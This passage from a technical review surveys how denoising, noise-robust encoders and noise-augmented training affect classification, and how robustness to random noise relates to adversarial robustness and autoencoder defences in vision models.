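Projecting the data onto $k$ dimensions while keeping the difference between the centres replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula, so the error falls for every finite $N$. For example, with $m = 1.5$, reducing 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the error from 26% to 20% with 100 labels per class, and from 7.5% to 7.1% with 5,000. The limit for large $N$ is 6.7%. The projection helps by removing dimensions that the classifier would otherwise have to learn to ignore, not by adding information.

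Turgeman and Tirer prove that unlabelled examples are enough to learn such a projection, because in their model only the direction between the classes has extra variance. In real data, the classes may differ in a faint detail, as in the two-direction example, and a projection learned without labels could discard it.

They also tested real networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and 0.4 in the training and test images. One classifier trained on the noisy images and another on the output of a denoiser. The percentage by which denoising cut the error first rose and then fell as the number of labelled images grew. With hardly any labels, both classifiers are close to guessing, and with very many, the one trained on noisy images has less to gain from denoising. The largest percentage cut was bigger at $\sigma = 0.25$ than at 0.4.

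The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean images that the other classifier never received, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data. However, a denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results. Classifying the codes of an encoder trained without labels worked better than classifying denoised images. This makes sense because a classifier needs only the features that separate the classes.

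Denoising helps in a simpler case, where a classifier was trained on clean images and cannot be retrained. The denoiser makes noisy inputs look more like the classifier's training images.

### Denoising first

There are three main ways to classify noisy data: denoise it first, train an encoder whose codes tolerate the noise, or train the classifier on noisy examples. Denoising first is the easiest to add to an existing system, but its benefit varies widely by task.

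Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoised but Not Improved*, tested whether denoising helps detect epileptic seizures from scalp electrodes. They used the same detector and training procedure throughout, retraining the detector for each of five denoising methods on recordings from 22 patients. Three were classical signal-processing methods, and the other two were neural networks trained to remove artificially added eye or muscle signals.

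None of the five methods gave a higher F1 score than the raw recordings. F1 combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were real. It was 0.681 on the raw recordings, and the two neural denoisers lowered it by 0.077 and 0.055. They also made the detector worse at ranking seizures above normal activity, so adjusting the alarm threshold could not recover the loss. Bao and colleagues suggest that the networks removed signals that resembled eye or muscle activity but that the detector had been using.

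One kind of preprocessing did help: passing the scalp recordings through a frozen autoencoder raised the F1 score to 0.749. Bao and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on recordings from electrodes inside the skull, which pick up much less interference. Its code consists of entries from four codebooks of 256 vectors each.

To find out why, Bao and colleagues computed six standard descriptors of each four-second window, such as how jagged the signal was, and compared seizure windows with normal ones. The distance between the two class averages barely changed, but the windows within each class became about a quarter less spread out, so the classes overlapped less.

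This suggests that a helpful code removes variation within a class, as a good denoiser should, while keeping the differences between classes. The study did not vary the codebook and the cleaner training data separately, so it isn't clear which produced the benefit. Bao and colleagues also did not compute the spread for the five unsuccessful methods, so those methods may also have reduced it and failed for another reason.

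Denoising recordings before classifying them did help with mouse calls. In *Training Set Synthesis for Bioacoustic Denoising* (2026), a classifier of ultrasonic calls reached an average F1 score of 89% across call types when trained on the output of a neural denoiser, compared with 83% on the original recordings. A conventional denoiser gave no overall gain, though it helped with one type of call whose small jumps in pitch often disappear in the noise. On recordings that neither the denoiser nor the classifier had trained on, the scores were 61% with the neural denoiser, 60% with the conventional one and 57% with none.

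### An encoder that learns to tolerate noise

Denoising first also means running the denoiser on every input, even after training. *Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses a denoiser only during training. Its encoder is DINOv2, which has no decoder and so is not an autoencoder. DINOv2 trains a "student" network to match the outputs of a slowly changing "teacher" network on differently cropped and altered versions of the same image.

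The method uses only noisy images. Lu and colleagues first train a denoiser, Neighbor2Neighbor, which takes two smaller images from neighbouring pixels of one noisy image and learns to predict one from the other. They then train DINOv2 on the denoised images, and finally continue training it on the original noisy images after resetting the learning rate and other schedules. They call this order, from easy to hard, a noise curriculum.

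For very heavy noise, they add another loss. They freeze a copy of the teacher from the denoised stage and give it the denoised version of each image. The student receives the noisy version with the same cropping and has to match the frozen teacher's output as well as its usual target. This resembles denoising training, except that the clean target is a network's output instead of an image.

The tests added Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 50$, 100 or 255 to pixel values from 0 to 255, and clipped the result. These levels equal about 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. At the highest level, many images are unrecognisable to a person. Lu and colleagues also tested shot noise and speckle noise, whose strength depends on pixel brightness.

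The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes tested on images with the same noise as in training. ImageNet-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and ImageNet-1k is the full set. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training | ImageNet-100, σ = 50, 200 epochs | ImageNet-100, σ = 100, 200 epochs | ImageNet-100, σ = 255, 200 epochs | ImageNet-100, σ = 255, 1,000 epochs | ImageNet-1k, σ = 100, 100 epochs | ImageNet-1k, σ = 255, 100 epochs |
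|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.0 | 55.4 | 35.8 | 56.8 | 70.7 | 51.0 |
| Curriculum | 72.8 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 |
| Curriculum with frozen teacher | – | – | 54.6 | 59.6 | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Denoise first, also at test time | 71.8 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 73.1 | 57.2 |

With clean images throughout, the accuracy was 74.1% on ImageNet-100 after 200 epochs, 81.4% after 1,000, and 79.0% on ImageNet-1k.

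The curriculum beat training on noisy images alone in every column, and its advantage was largest when training was short. At $\sigma = 255$ on ImageNet-100, the version with the frozen teacher led noisy training by 18.8 points after 200 epochs and by 2.8 points after 1,000. The lead of denoising first over noisy training shrank from 21.2 points to 3.7. This fits the argument that noisy images contain all the information in the denoised ones, so an encoder with enough training can find most of it without help.

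The main result, a gain of 4.8 points on ImageNet-1k at $\sigma = 255$, may be somewhat overstated. Another table in the paper lists the same method at 54.9% instead of 55.8%, which would make the gain 3.9 points. The method also used more computation than the baseline's 100 epochs, because its frozen teacher trained for 100 epochs on denoised images before the encoder trained for 70 epochs on noisy ones. The plain curriculum stayed within 100 epochs and gained 2.5 points.

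Denoising first was still slightly better on noisy test images in most of these comparisons, but it was often worse on clean ones. After training at $\sigma = 255$ on ImageNet-1k, the curriculum with the frozen teacher scored 65.6% on clean images, compared with 64.1% for the encoder trained only on denoised images. Lu and colleagues attribute this to information the denoiser removes. On ImageNet-100 at the same noise level, even the encoder trained only on noisy images beat the one trained on denoised images, 58.8% to 56.7%.

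The codes were also useful for finding photographs of the same building. At $\sigma = 255$, the average precision on a set of Paris landmarks was 18.5% after noisy training and 33.7% with either the frozen teacher or denoising first. On five other encoders, the curriculum improved probe accuracy at $\sigma = 100$ by 0.9 to 5.8 points, much less than the 12.7 points for DINOv2. All of these tests used synthetic noise, and the test noise matched the training noise except in the tests on clean images.

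### A sparse code trained on noisy inputs

*SOSAE* applies the same idea to an ordinary autoencoder, with one layer each for the encoder and decoder. Its loss includes the penalty $\sum_k (1+\alpha)^k\,|h_k|$, where $h_k$ is the $k$th number in the code and $\alpha$ is positive. The weight on each number grows exponentially with its position, so training pushes the useful numbers to the front and the zeros to the end, where the user can cut them off. The loss also includes the contractive penalty on the encoder Jacobian.

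Without noise, the shorter codes were at least as useful as those of a contractive autoencoder. On MNIST, a classifier reached 97.58% accuracy using 94-number codes, compared with 96.75% using the contractive autoencoder's 400-number codes. On CIFAR-10, it reached 46.79% using 208 numbers, compared with 45.62% using 800.

With noisy training inputs, *SOSAE* reports accuracy 4.5% to 5.2% higher than a denoising autoencoder under Gaussian noise at levels from 0.05 to 0.5, and 2.5% to 6.0% higher under masking. Its codes were up to 3.56 times shorter under Gaussian noise and 2.28 to 2.77 times shorter under masking. The codes grew longer as more pixels were masked, perhaps because filling in more missing pixels takes more features.

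The size of this gain is hard to judge because the description of the noise experiment does not name the dataset. Five points would be a large difference on MNIST, where all the autoencoders in the clean comparison scored above 96%, but less striking on CIFAR-10, where they scored around 45%. It is also unclear whether the test images were noisy. Since the method combines three changes (the sparsity penalty, the contractive penalty and a shorter code), the comparison does not show which of them helped.

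### Detecting abnormal heartbeats

An autoencoder trained only on normal examples can also detect anomalies without a separate classifier, by flagging inputs that it reconstructs badly. Russo, Silvestri and Tibermacine (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ECG Signals Using Denoising Autoencoders*, compared denoising and contractive training on this task. They used ECG5000, a set of 5,000 heartbeats with 140 measurements each, and compressed each heartbeat to a code of eight numbers. They trained the denoising networks with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ and the contractive ones with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$.

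The table gives two accuracies in per cent. The reconstruction column shows the accuracy of flagging abnormal beats by the size of the reconstruction error, and the code column shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on labelled codes.

| Network | Training | Reconstruction | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Denoising | 97.73 | 93.10 |
| Fully connected | Contractive | 95.69 | 87.40 |
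| Fully connected | Both | 95.50 | 87.60 |
| Convolutional | Denoising | 94.94 | 91.00 |
| Convolutional | Contractive | 94.51 | 58.00 |
| LSTM (processes the beat step by step) | Denoising | 93.60 | 54.90 |

Denoising training did better than contractive training in both networks where the two were tried, and contractive training took 10 to 15 times as long. Combining them did not help. Rifai and colleagues had found the contractive autoencoder slightly better on digits, but they chose the penalty strength by classification error. A badly chosen strength may explain some of the difference here.

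The contractive convolutional network's encoder gave almost the same code to every heartbeat, which made the code nearly useless. Its reconstruction error still detected abnormal beats almost as well as the denoising version's did. A decoder that always receives the same code can only produce one average normal heartbeat. Normal beats resemble that output and abnormal ones do not, which would be enough to separate them. A good result on one downstream task therefore does not prove that the code is informative.

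Russo and colleagues did not add noise to the test signals, so they did not test robustness to noise directly. They also did not include an ordinary autoencoder for comparison, so their results cannot show whether denoising training helped. The threshold for a "large" error depended on the errors of abnormal beats, so the detection was not fully unsupervised.

### Self-supervised encoders on corrupted images

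Large vision encoders usually train without labels, on tasks made from the images themselves. Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to fill in hidden pixels, while DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, learns to match different views of an image without reconstructing pixels. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compares the two with linear probes on corrupted ImageNet images. The accuracies below are for the mildest and strongest of five severity levels.

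| Corruption | DINO, mildest | DINO, strongest | MAE, mildest | MAE, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 44.8 |
| Pixelation | 68.7 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 46.8 |
| Zoom blur | 69.4 | 64.9 | 64.1 | 51.3 |

The masked autoencoder lost about twice as much accuracy under Gaussian noise, 16.8 points against 8.6. A theoretical analysis of linear models in the same paper suggests that this is because a network trained to reconstruct pixels must represent whatever contributes most to them, including strong noise, unless alterations to the training images teach it to ignore that noise. Training a network only to match two views lets it discard anything that differs between them.

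Fine-tuning with labels makes masked autoencoders more robust, but noise remains one of their weak points. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed above 75% for many ImageNet-C corruptions, including all the weather effects, but fell more steeply under the noise types. The paper also compares the codes of clean and blurred images. At the strongest blur, accuracy was 80.8% and the average cosine similarity between clean and blurred codes was 0.79, with about 0.92 for correctly classified images and 0.29 for misclassified ones. This is more direct evidence than usual that a stable code goes with a correct decision, though it covers only ten selected classes with 50 images each. The stability may also come from the fine-tuning, which used labels, rather than from the masked training.

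Predicting codes instead of pixels appears to help with noise-like damage but not with missing regions. *PhiJEPA* (2026) trains an encoder to predict the codes of hidden parts of an image. At the middle severity level, it kept 64.9% accuracy under changes in appearance, compared with 54.3% for a simpler encoder of the same family. When a large object covered part of the image, it kept 47.1%, compared with 50.9% for the simpler encoder. For video, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, which also predicts codes, handled corrupted clips better than a fine-tuned masked autoencoder, even though V-JEPA 2's encoder stayed frozen.

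### Training the classifier on noisy data

The simplest option is to add noise to the classifier's own training images, without a denoiser or separate encoder. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied the share of training images that were corrupted. Corrupting 5% to 10% of these images gave most of the benefit on a fully corrupted test set, and accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. Salt-and-pepper noise at its highest intensity gave the most robust classifiers, and Gaussian blur helped least.

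This approach needs labelled examples, but noise is easy to add, so one labelled image can provide many noisy ones. The approach also avoids the risk that a denoiser erases something the classifier needs, since the labels determine what the classifier learns to keep. Its weakness, which Turgeman and Tirer measured, appears when labels are scarce. A classifier trained directly on noisy images then has to learn both the classes and the noise from the same few examples, whereas a denoiser or an encoder can learn about the noise from unlabelled images.

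## What happens when the noise differs from the noise seen in training?

Most of the experiments so far tested a network on the same noise it trained on. In use, the noise may be stronger, weaker or of another kind, or an attacker may choose it to do as much damage as possible.

### A different noise level

A linear denoiser trained with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_0$ multiplies the input's component along a direction of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\sigma_0^2)$, and it keeps using that factor when the noise changes. The table gives its expected squared error for $v = 0.25$.

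| Test noise | Copying the input | Trained at 0.1 (keeps 96%) | Trained at 0.5 (keeps 50%) | Best factor for this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.313 | 0.200 |

The network trained at noise level 0.5 removes too much when the noise is mild. It halves the signal even though there is little noise to remove, and its error is 6.5 times that of copying the input. The network trained at 0.1 removes too little when the noise is strong. At a test level of 1.0, even the network trained at 0.5 has a higher error than the 0.25 that would result from always outputting zero.

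Training on several noise levels does not solve this problem for a linear network. If half the training inputs have noise of 0.1 and half have 0.5, the network's scaling factor settles at 0.66. The error on the milder noise is then 0.034, more than three times the error from copying the input unchanged.

A nonlinear network can do better because it can treat each input differently, and a noisy image usually reveals how noisy it is. If the clean images lay in a flat 10-dimensional subspace of 784 pixels, the other 774 directions would contain only noise. Their average squared value would give the noise level to within about 2.5%.

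*Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for blind denoisers, which train on a range of noise levels without receiving the level as an input. The best possible blind denoiser averages the ideal corrections for all levels, weighted by how probable each level is given the input. When the input determines the level, this average is the right correction, so the network does almost as well as if it had been given the level. Determining the level from the input requires data with far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels. With clean data confined to a plane, a generator built on such a denoiser failed when the whole space had two dimensions and worked when it had 500.

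The alternative is to tell the network the noise level. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) contrasts two image denoisers: FFDNet, which takes a map of the noise level as an extra input, and DnCNN, which works blind, without that input. Providing the level helps only if it is correct. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that in diffusion models the actual noise in a half-finished image can fall faster than the schedule assumes. The network then receives too high a level, and the finished images lose detail.

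### Networks without additive constants

Training over a range of levels leaves open what happens outside it. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, trained DnCNN on noise of up to 30 or 55 grey levels (on the 0 to 255 scale) and tested it on stronger noise. For any one input $y$, a network of rectified linear units computes

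$$f(y) = A_y\,y + b_y,$$

where $A_y$ is the Jacobian at $y$ and $b_y$ is the combined effect of the constants, called biases, that each layer adds. Within the training range $b_y$ was small. Beyond it, $b_y$ grew explosively, and the network removed much less noise than the image contained.

Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant from the network. The network then satisfies $f(\alpha y) = \alpha f(y)$ for any positive $\alpha$, so scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. A patch with a contrast of 50 grey levels under noise of 90 becomes the same problem, apart from a factor of nine, as a patch with a contrast of 5.6 under noise of 10. Photographs contain many low-contrast patches, so a network trained on mild noise has already been trained on similar problems. This explanation is plausible, but Mohan and colleagues say that their observations do not fully explain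 the generalisation. Removing the constants is also not enough by itself, since the linear denoiser in the table has none and still fails. The network also has to change $A_y$ from input to input.

The bias-free networks seem to let fewer directions through as the noise grows. Most singular values of $A_y$ were close to zero, and the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of directions the network lets through, fell in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The error is about that number times $\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$ roughly doubles the error. In an autoencoder that always lets through the same number of directions, the noise error would quadruple.

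Mohan and colleagues compared four network designs with and without additive constants (bias terms). All four performed much worse at noise levels outside the training range when they had bias terms, but not when the terms were removed. A bias-free network trained on noise levels up to 10 still worked at a level of 90.

Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, trained a network of 0.82 million weights on noise levels up to about 64. At a level of 200, the network raised the PSNR from 7.4 to 20.0 dB. The paper does not test a matching network with constants, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from leaving them out. Markou also warns that adding a single LayerNorm, a standard component of modern networks, destroys the scaling property, so one has to check each trained network for it.

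Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, avoid this restriction with a wrapper that subtracts the image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs any network, and then reverses both steps. The result satisfies $f(ay + b) = af(y) + b$, where $b$ is a uniform change in brightness, and they prove that every function with this property can be written in this form. They trained SwinIR, a transformer that restores images, at a noise level of 10 and tested it at 90. The plain version left the image badly degraded, while the wrapped version stayed stable. When the training and test noise matched, the wrapper reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On one test set, DnCNN scored 34.77 dB with the wrapper and 34.92 dB without it at a level of 10, and 27.22 dB with it and 27.17 dB without it at 50.

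None of this work measures a latent code. DnCNN has a direct connection from input to output and no narrow layer, so the results concern only the reconstruction. Dropping the constants from the sigmoid encoders of early autoencoders would not give them the scaling property, because doubling the input of a sigmoid does not double its output. The wrapper could still be used with them, but noise raises the standard deviation it divides by. This scales down the clean signal in the normalised image, so the code would probably still drift as the noise grew.

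### A different kind of noise

For a linear denoiser, only the mean and variance of independent pixel noise matter, so replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise of the same variance has no effect. Mohan and colleagues found that this carries over to their networks, which also handled uniform noise after training on Gaussian noise. When the images were blurred as well as noisy, the bias-free networks generalised to new noise levels but not to new amounts of blur.

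In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. Their results on the ImageNet-C corruptions show how far the benefit of training with noise extends. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
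|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

The gain transferred almost completely to the other two kinds of pixel noise, but training with noise made the classifier worse under fog and reduced contrast. Both make real detail fainter, and a network that has learned to treat faint variation as noise will probably discard that detail.

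Small differences in how a benchmark stores its images can matter just as much. The noise-trained classifier labelled 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise when the program added the noise directly, but only 10% when tested on the published copies of the same test, which are saved as JPEG files.

Robustness to other corruptions transfers even less. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise inside a classifier, shaped to match how its activations respond to one kind of change in the image. The resulting robustness to everyday changes was largely limited to the kind used to shape the noise, notably for rotation, motion blur and partly hidden objects.

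### Outliers and squared error

Squared error is the natural loss if the errors are Gaussian. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is $e^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so minimising the squared error $e^2$ gives the output under which the observed errors are most probable. Faulty sensors and transmission errors often produce a few very large values that a Gaussian would almost never generate. Squared error works badly for these because its gradient, $2e$, grows without limit. One error of 5 contributes as much to the gradient as fifty errors of 0.1.

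Kundu, Kanjilal and Uysal (2026), in *Robust Learning under Non-Gaussian Noise with Adaptive Log-Correntropy Loss*, replace squared error with

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{|e|}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ sets the scale and $\alpha$, which is above 1, sets the shape. Training adjusts both along with the network's weights. With $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 0.25$, the gradient rises to 4 at an error of 0.25, then falls to 1.9 at an error of 1 and 0.4 at an error of 5. Training therefore almost ignores extreme outliers.

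Kundu and colleagues trained autoencoders on images with Cauchy noise, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, plus random spikes. In the strong setting for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Cauchy noise alone shifts half the pixels by more than 1.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The noise was milder for the colour datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs of SVHN. They then trained a classifier on the codes. The table gives its accuracy in per cent under the strong setting. The middle column shows results for an earlier robust loss whose parameters they tuned by search and then held fixed.

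| Dataset | Squared error | Fixed robust loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.45 | 85.82 | 88.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.73 | 72.24 | 74.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.07 | 57.91 | 58.58 |
| SVHN | 71.50 | 72.15 | 73.66 |

Over five runs, the difference between the adaptive and fixed losses was statistically significant on the other three datasets but not on CIFAR-10. Under weak noise, the adaptive loss still performed best on every dataset, but its lead over squared error shrank to about half a point on all of them except CIFAR-10, where it was 3.7 points.

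The outlier explanation does not fit this experiment well, because the targets are clean images and the decoder ends in a sigmoid, so no error can exceed 1. The new loss does change the best output when the input is ambiguous. For the earlier pixel with a 75% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being 0, the best output is 0.75 under squared error and about 0.98 under this loss with $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 0.25$. A network that outputs one plausible image rather than an average may produce codes that are easier to classify. The outlier explanation would apply in full where the targets contain corrupted values, as in datasets without clean images.

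There are further reasons for caution. The loss falls whenever $c$ rises, whatever the errors are, because the formula leaves out the normalising term of the matching probability density. Training therefore tends to push $c$ towards its preset upper limit, which would make the loss less adaptive than it sounds. Kundu and colleagues also used weight decay only with the new loss, after preliminary tests in which it did not help the other two. Finally, the test noise matched the training noise, so the results show how to train on heavy-tailed noise but not what happens when the noise changes, which Kundu and colleagues leave to future work.

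### Random and worst-case disturbances

Suppose an encoder with 1,000 inputs has a Jacobian with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.1. The squared Frobenius norm is $10 + 9.9 = 19.9$, so Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves the code by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{19.9} \approx 0.45$. The noise has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$. An adversarial disturbance of the same length along one of the ten sensitive directions would move the code by 3.2, about seven times as far, so a disturbance a seventh as long would move the code as far as the random noise does.

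Regularisation can make the code less sensitive to random noise without making it less sensitive to worst-case noise. If training reduced the 990 small singular values to zero, the squared displacement under random noise would halve, but an adversary could still move the code by 3.2. Shrinking the ten large values would limit the adversary, but the encoder uses the corresponding directions to tell images apart. These figures assume that the Jacobian is constant over the whole distance, which is true of real encoders only for very small changes.

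Classifiers have the same gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier is more robust to random noise than to an adversary, by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to classifiers with slightly curved decision boundaries and to an intermediate case where an adversary picks the worst disturbance within a small, randomly chosen subspace. Good image classifiers remained vulnerable to such disturbances.

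### Do errors under noise predict adversarial errors?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors under Gaussian noise and adversarial errors have the same cause. Suppose a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes an image across it with probability $\mu$. The distance from the clean image to the boundary is then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

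where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. So a network that survives 99% of disturbances of length 5.5 has an error more than 20 times closer, without anything strange about its boundary.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The closest errors that an attack could find lay at roughly the distances the formula predicts. They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. If the error rate under noise is $\mu$, below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie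 within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem does not cover clean images, which adversaries usually start from. For those, the link is supported only by the measurements, and an MNIST classifier trained against attacks is a known exception. It resisted small adversarial changes but did no better under noise.

Conversely, the formula implies that reducing errors under noise adds little protection. Cutting the error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ from 1% to 0.01% moves the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.37.

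Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that random noise can fail to reveal a network's vulnerability to small adversarial changes. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and such changes fooled the networks on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random disturbances on each of the fooled images. When the disturbances were twice the length of the successful attack, at least one caused an error for only 0.17% of images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

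In their theory, a random disturbance of length $\delta$ crosses a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\tfrac12(1-\epsilon^2/\delta^2)^{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 5\epsilon$, this is about 3 in $10^{28}$. The measured rate is 2.6%, so the bound predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Either the boundaries curve or the simple attack missed closer errors.

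Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved robustness to adversarial attacks, though less than training on adversarial examples did. But Sutton and colleagues found that even large training noise made networks only slightly harder to attack and greatly reduced their accuracy. The slow gain in the formula is compatible with both results.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent. Their tests cover a broader range of changes, including rotations, blur and loss of contrast, for which Ford and colleagues also found a more complicated relationship. Adversarial robustness seems to be linked specifically to noise robustness. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* supports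 this. Internal noise modelled on a classifier's response to Gaussian noise protected it against adversaries about as well as internal noise modelled on its response to attacks. Internal noise modelled on its responses to other everyday corruptions protected it less well.

Ford and colleagues propose using this link to check defences. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including one that put a denoiser in front of the classifier. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion early.

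### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

An autoencoder that reconstructs each image before the classifier receives it should, in principle, remove adversarial perturbations along with other noise. In an early test, Gu and Rigazio found that this worked against attacks computed for the classifier alone but failed against attacks computed for the autoencoder and classifier together. The two form a single longer network, and an attacker can compute its derivatives too.

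In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò therefore used only this harder test, called a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows all the weights of both networks. They compared ordinary, denoising, contractive and variational autoencoders with codes of 128 numbers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of Belgian traffic signs. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error, and capped how much any pixel could change.

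Adding Gaussian noise during training helped most, and networks trained with stronger noise, up to $\sigma = 0.4$, generally kept more accuracy under attack. Reconstructing the clean image instead of the noisy one clearly improved results further for the ordinary autoencoder on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for the variational autoencoder on MNIST, and did no harm elsewhere. The contractive penalty helped variational autoencoders slightly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but otherwise made no significant difference or lowered accuracy.

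Hlihor and colleagues also added noise to the code at test time by scaling up the spread of the variational encoder's distribution. This improved accuracy against large disturbances, but strong scaling reduced accuracy on clean images. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because they switched the sampling off while computing the attack, reasoning that random gradients would weaken the attacker. An attack that averaged the gradients over many samples would account for the randomness and could well be stronger.

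Hlihor and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders spread their codes about three times as widely as variational ones, while attacks moved the codes of both by similar distances. The ordinary codes were therefore more stable relative to their spread, but the researchers could not link this to a clear advantage in accuracy. They list their use of a single attack and fairly easy datasets as limits of the study.
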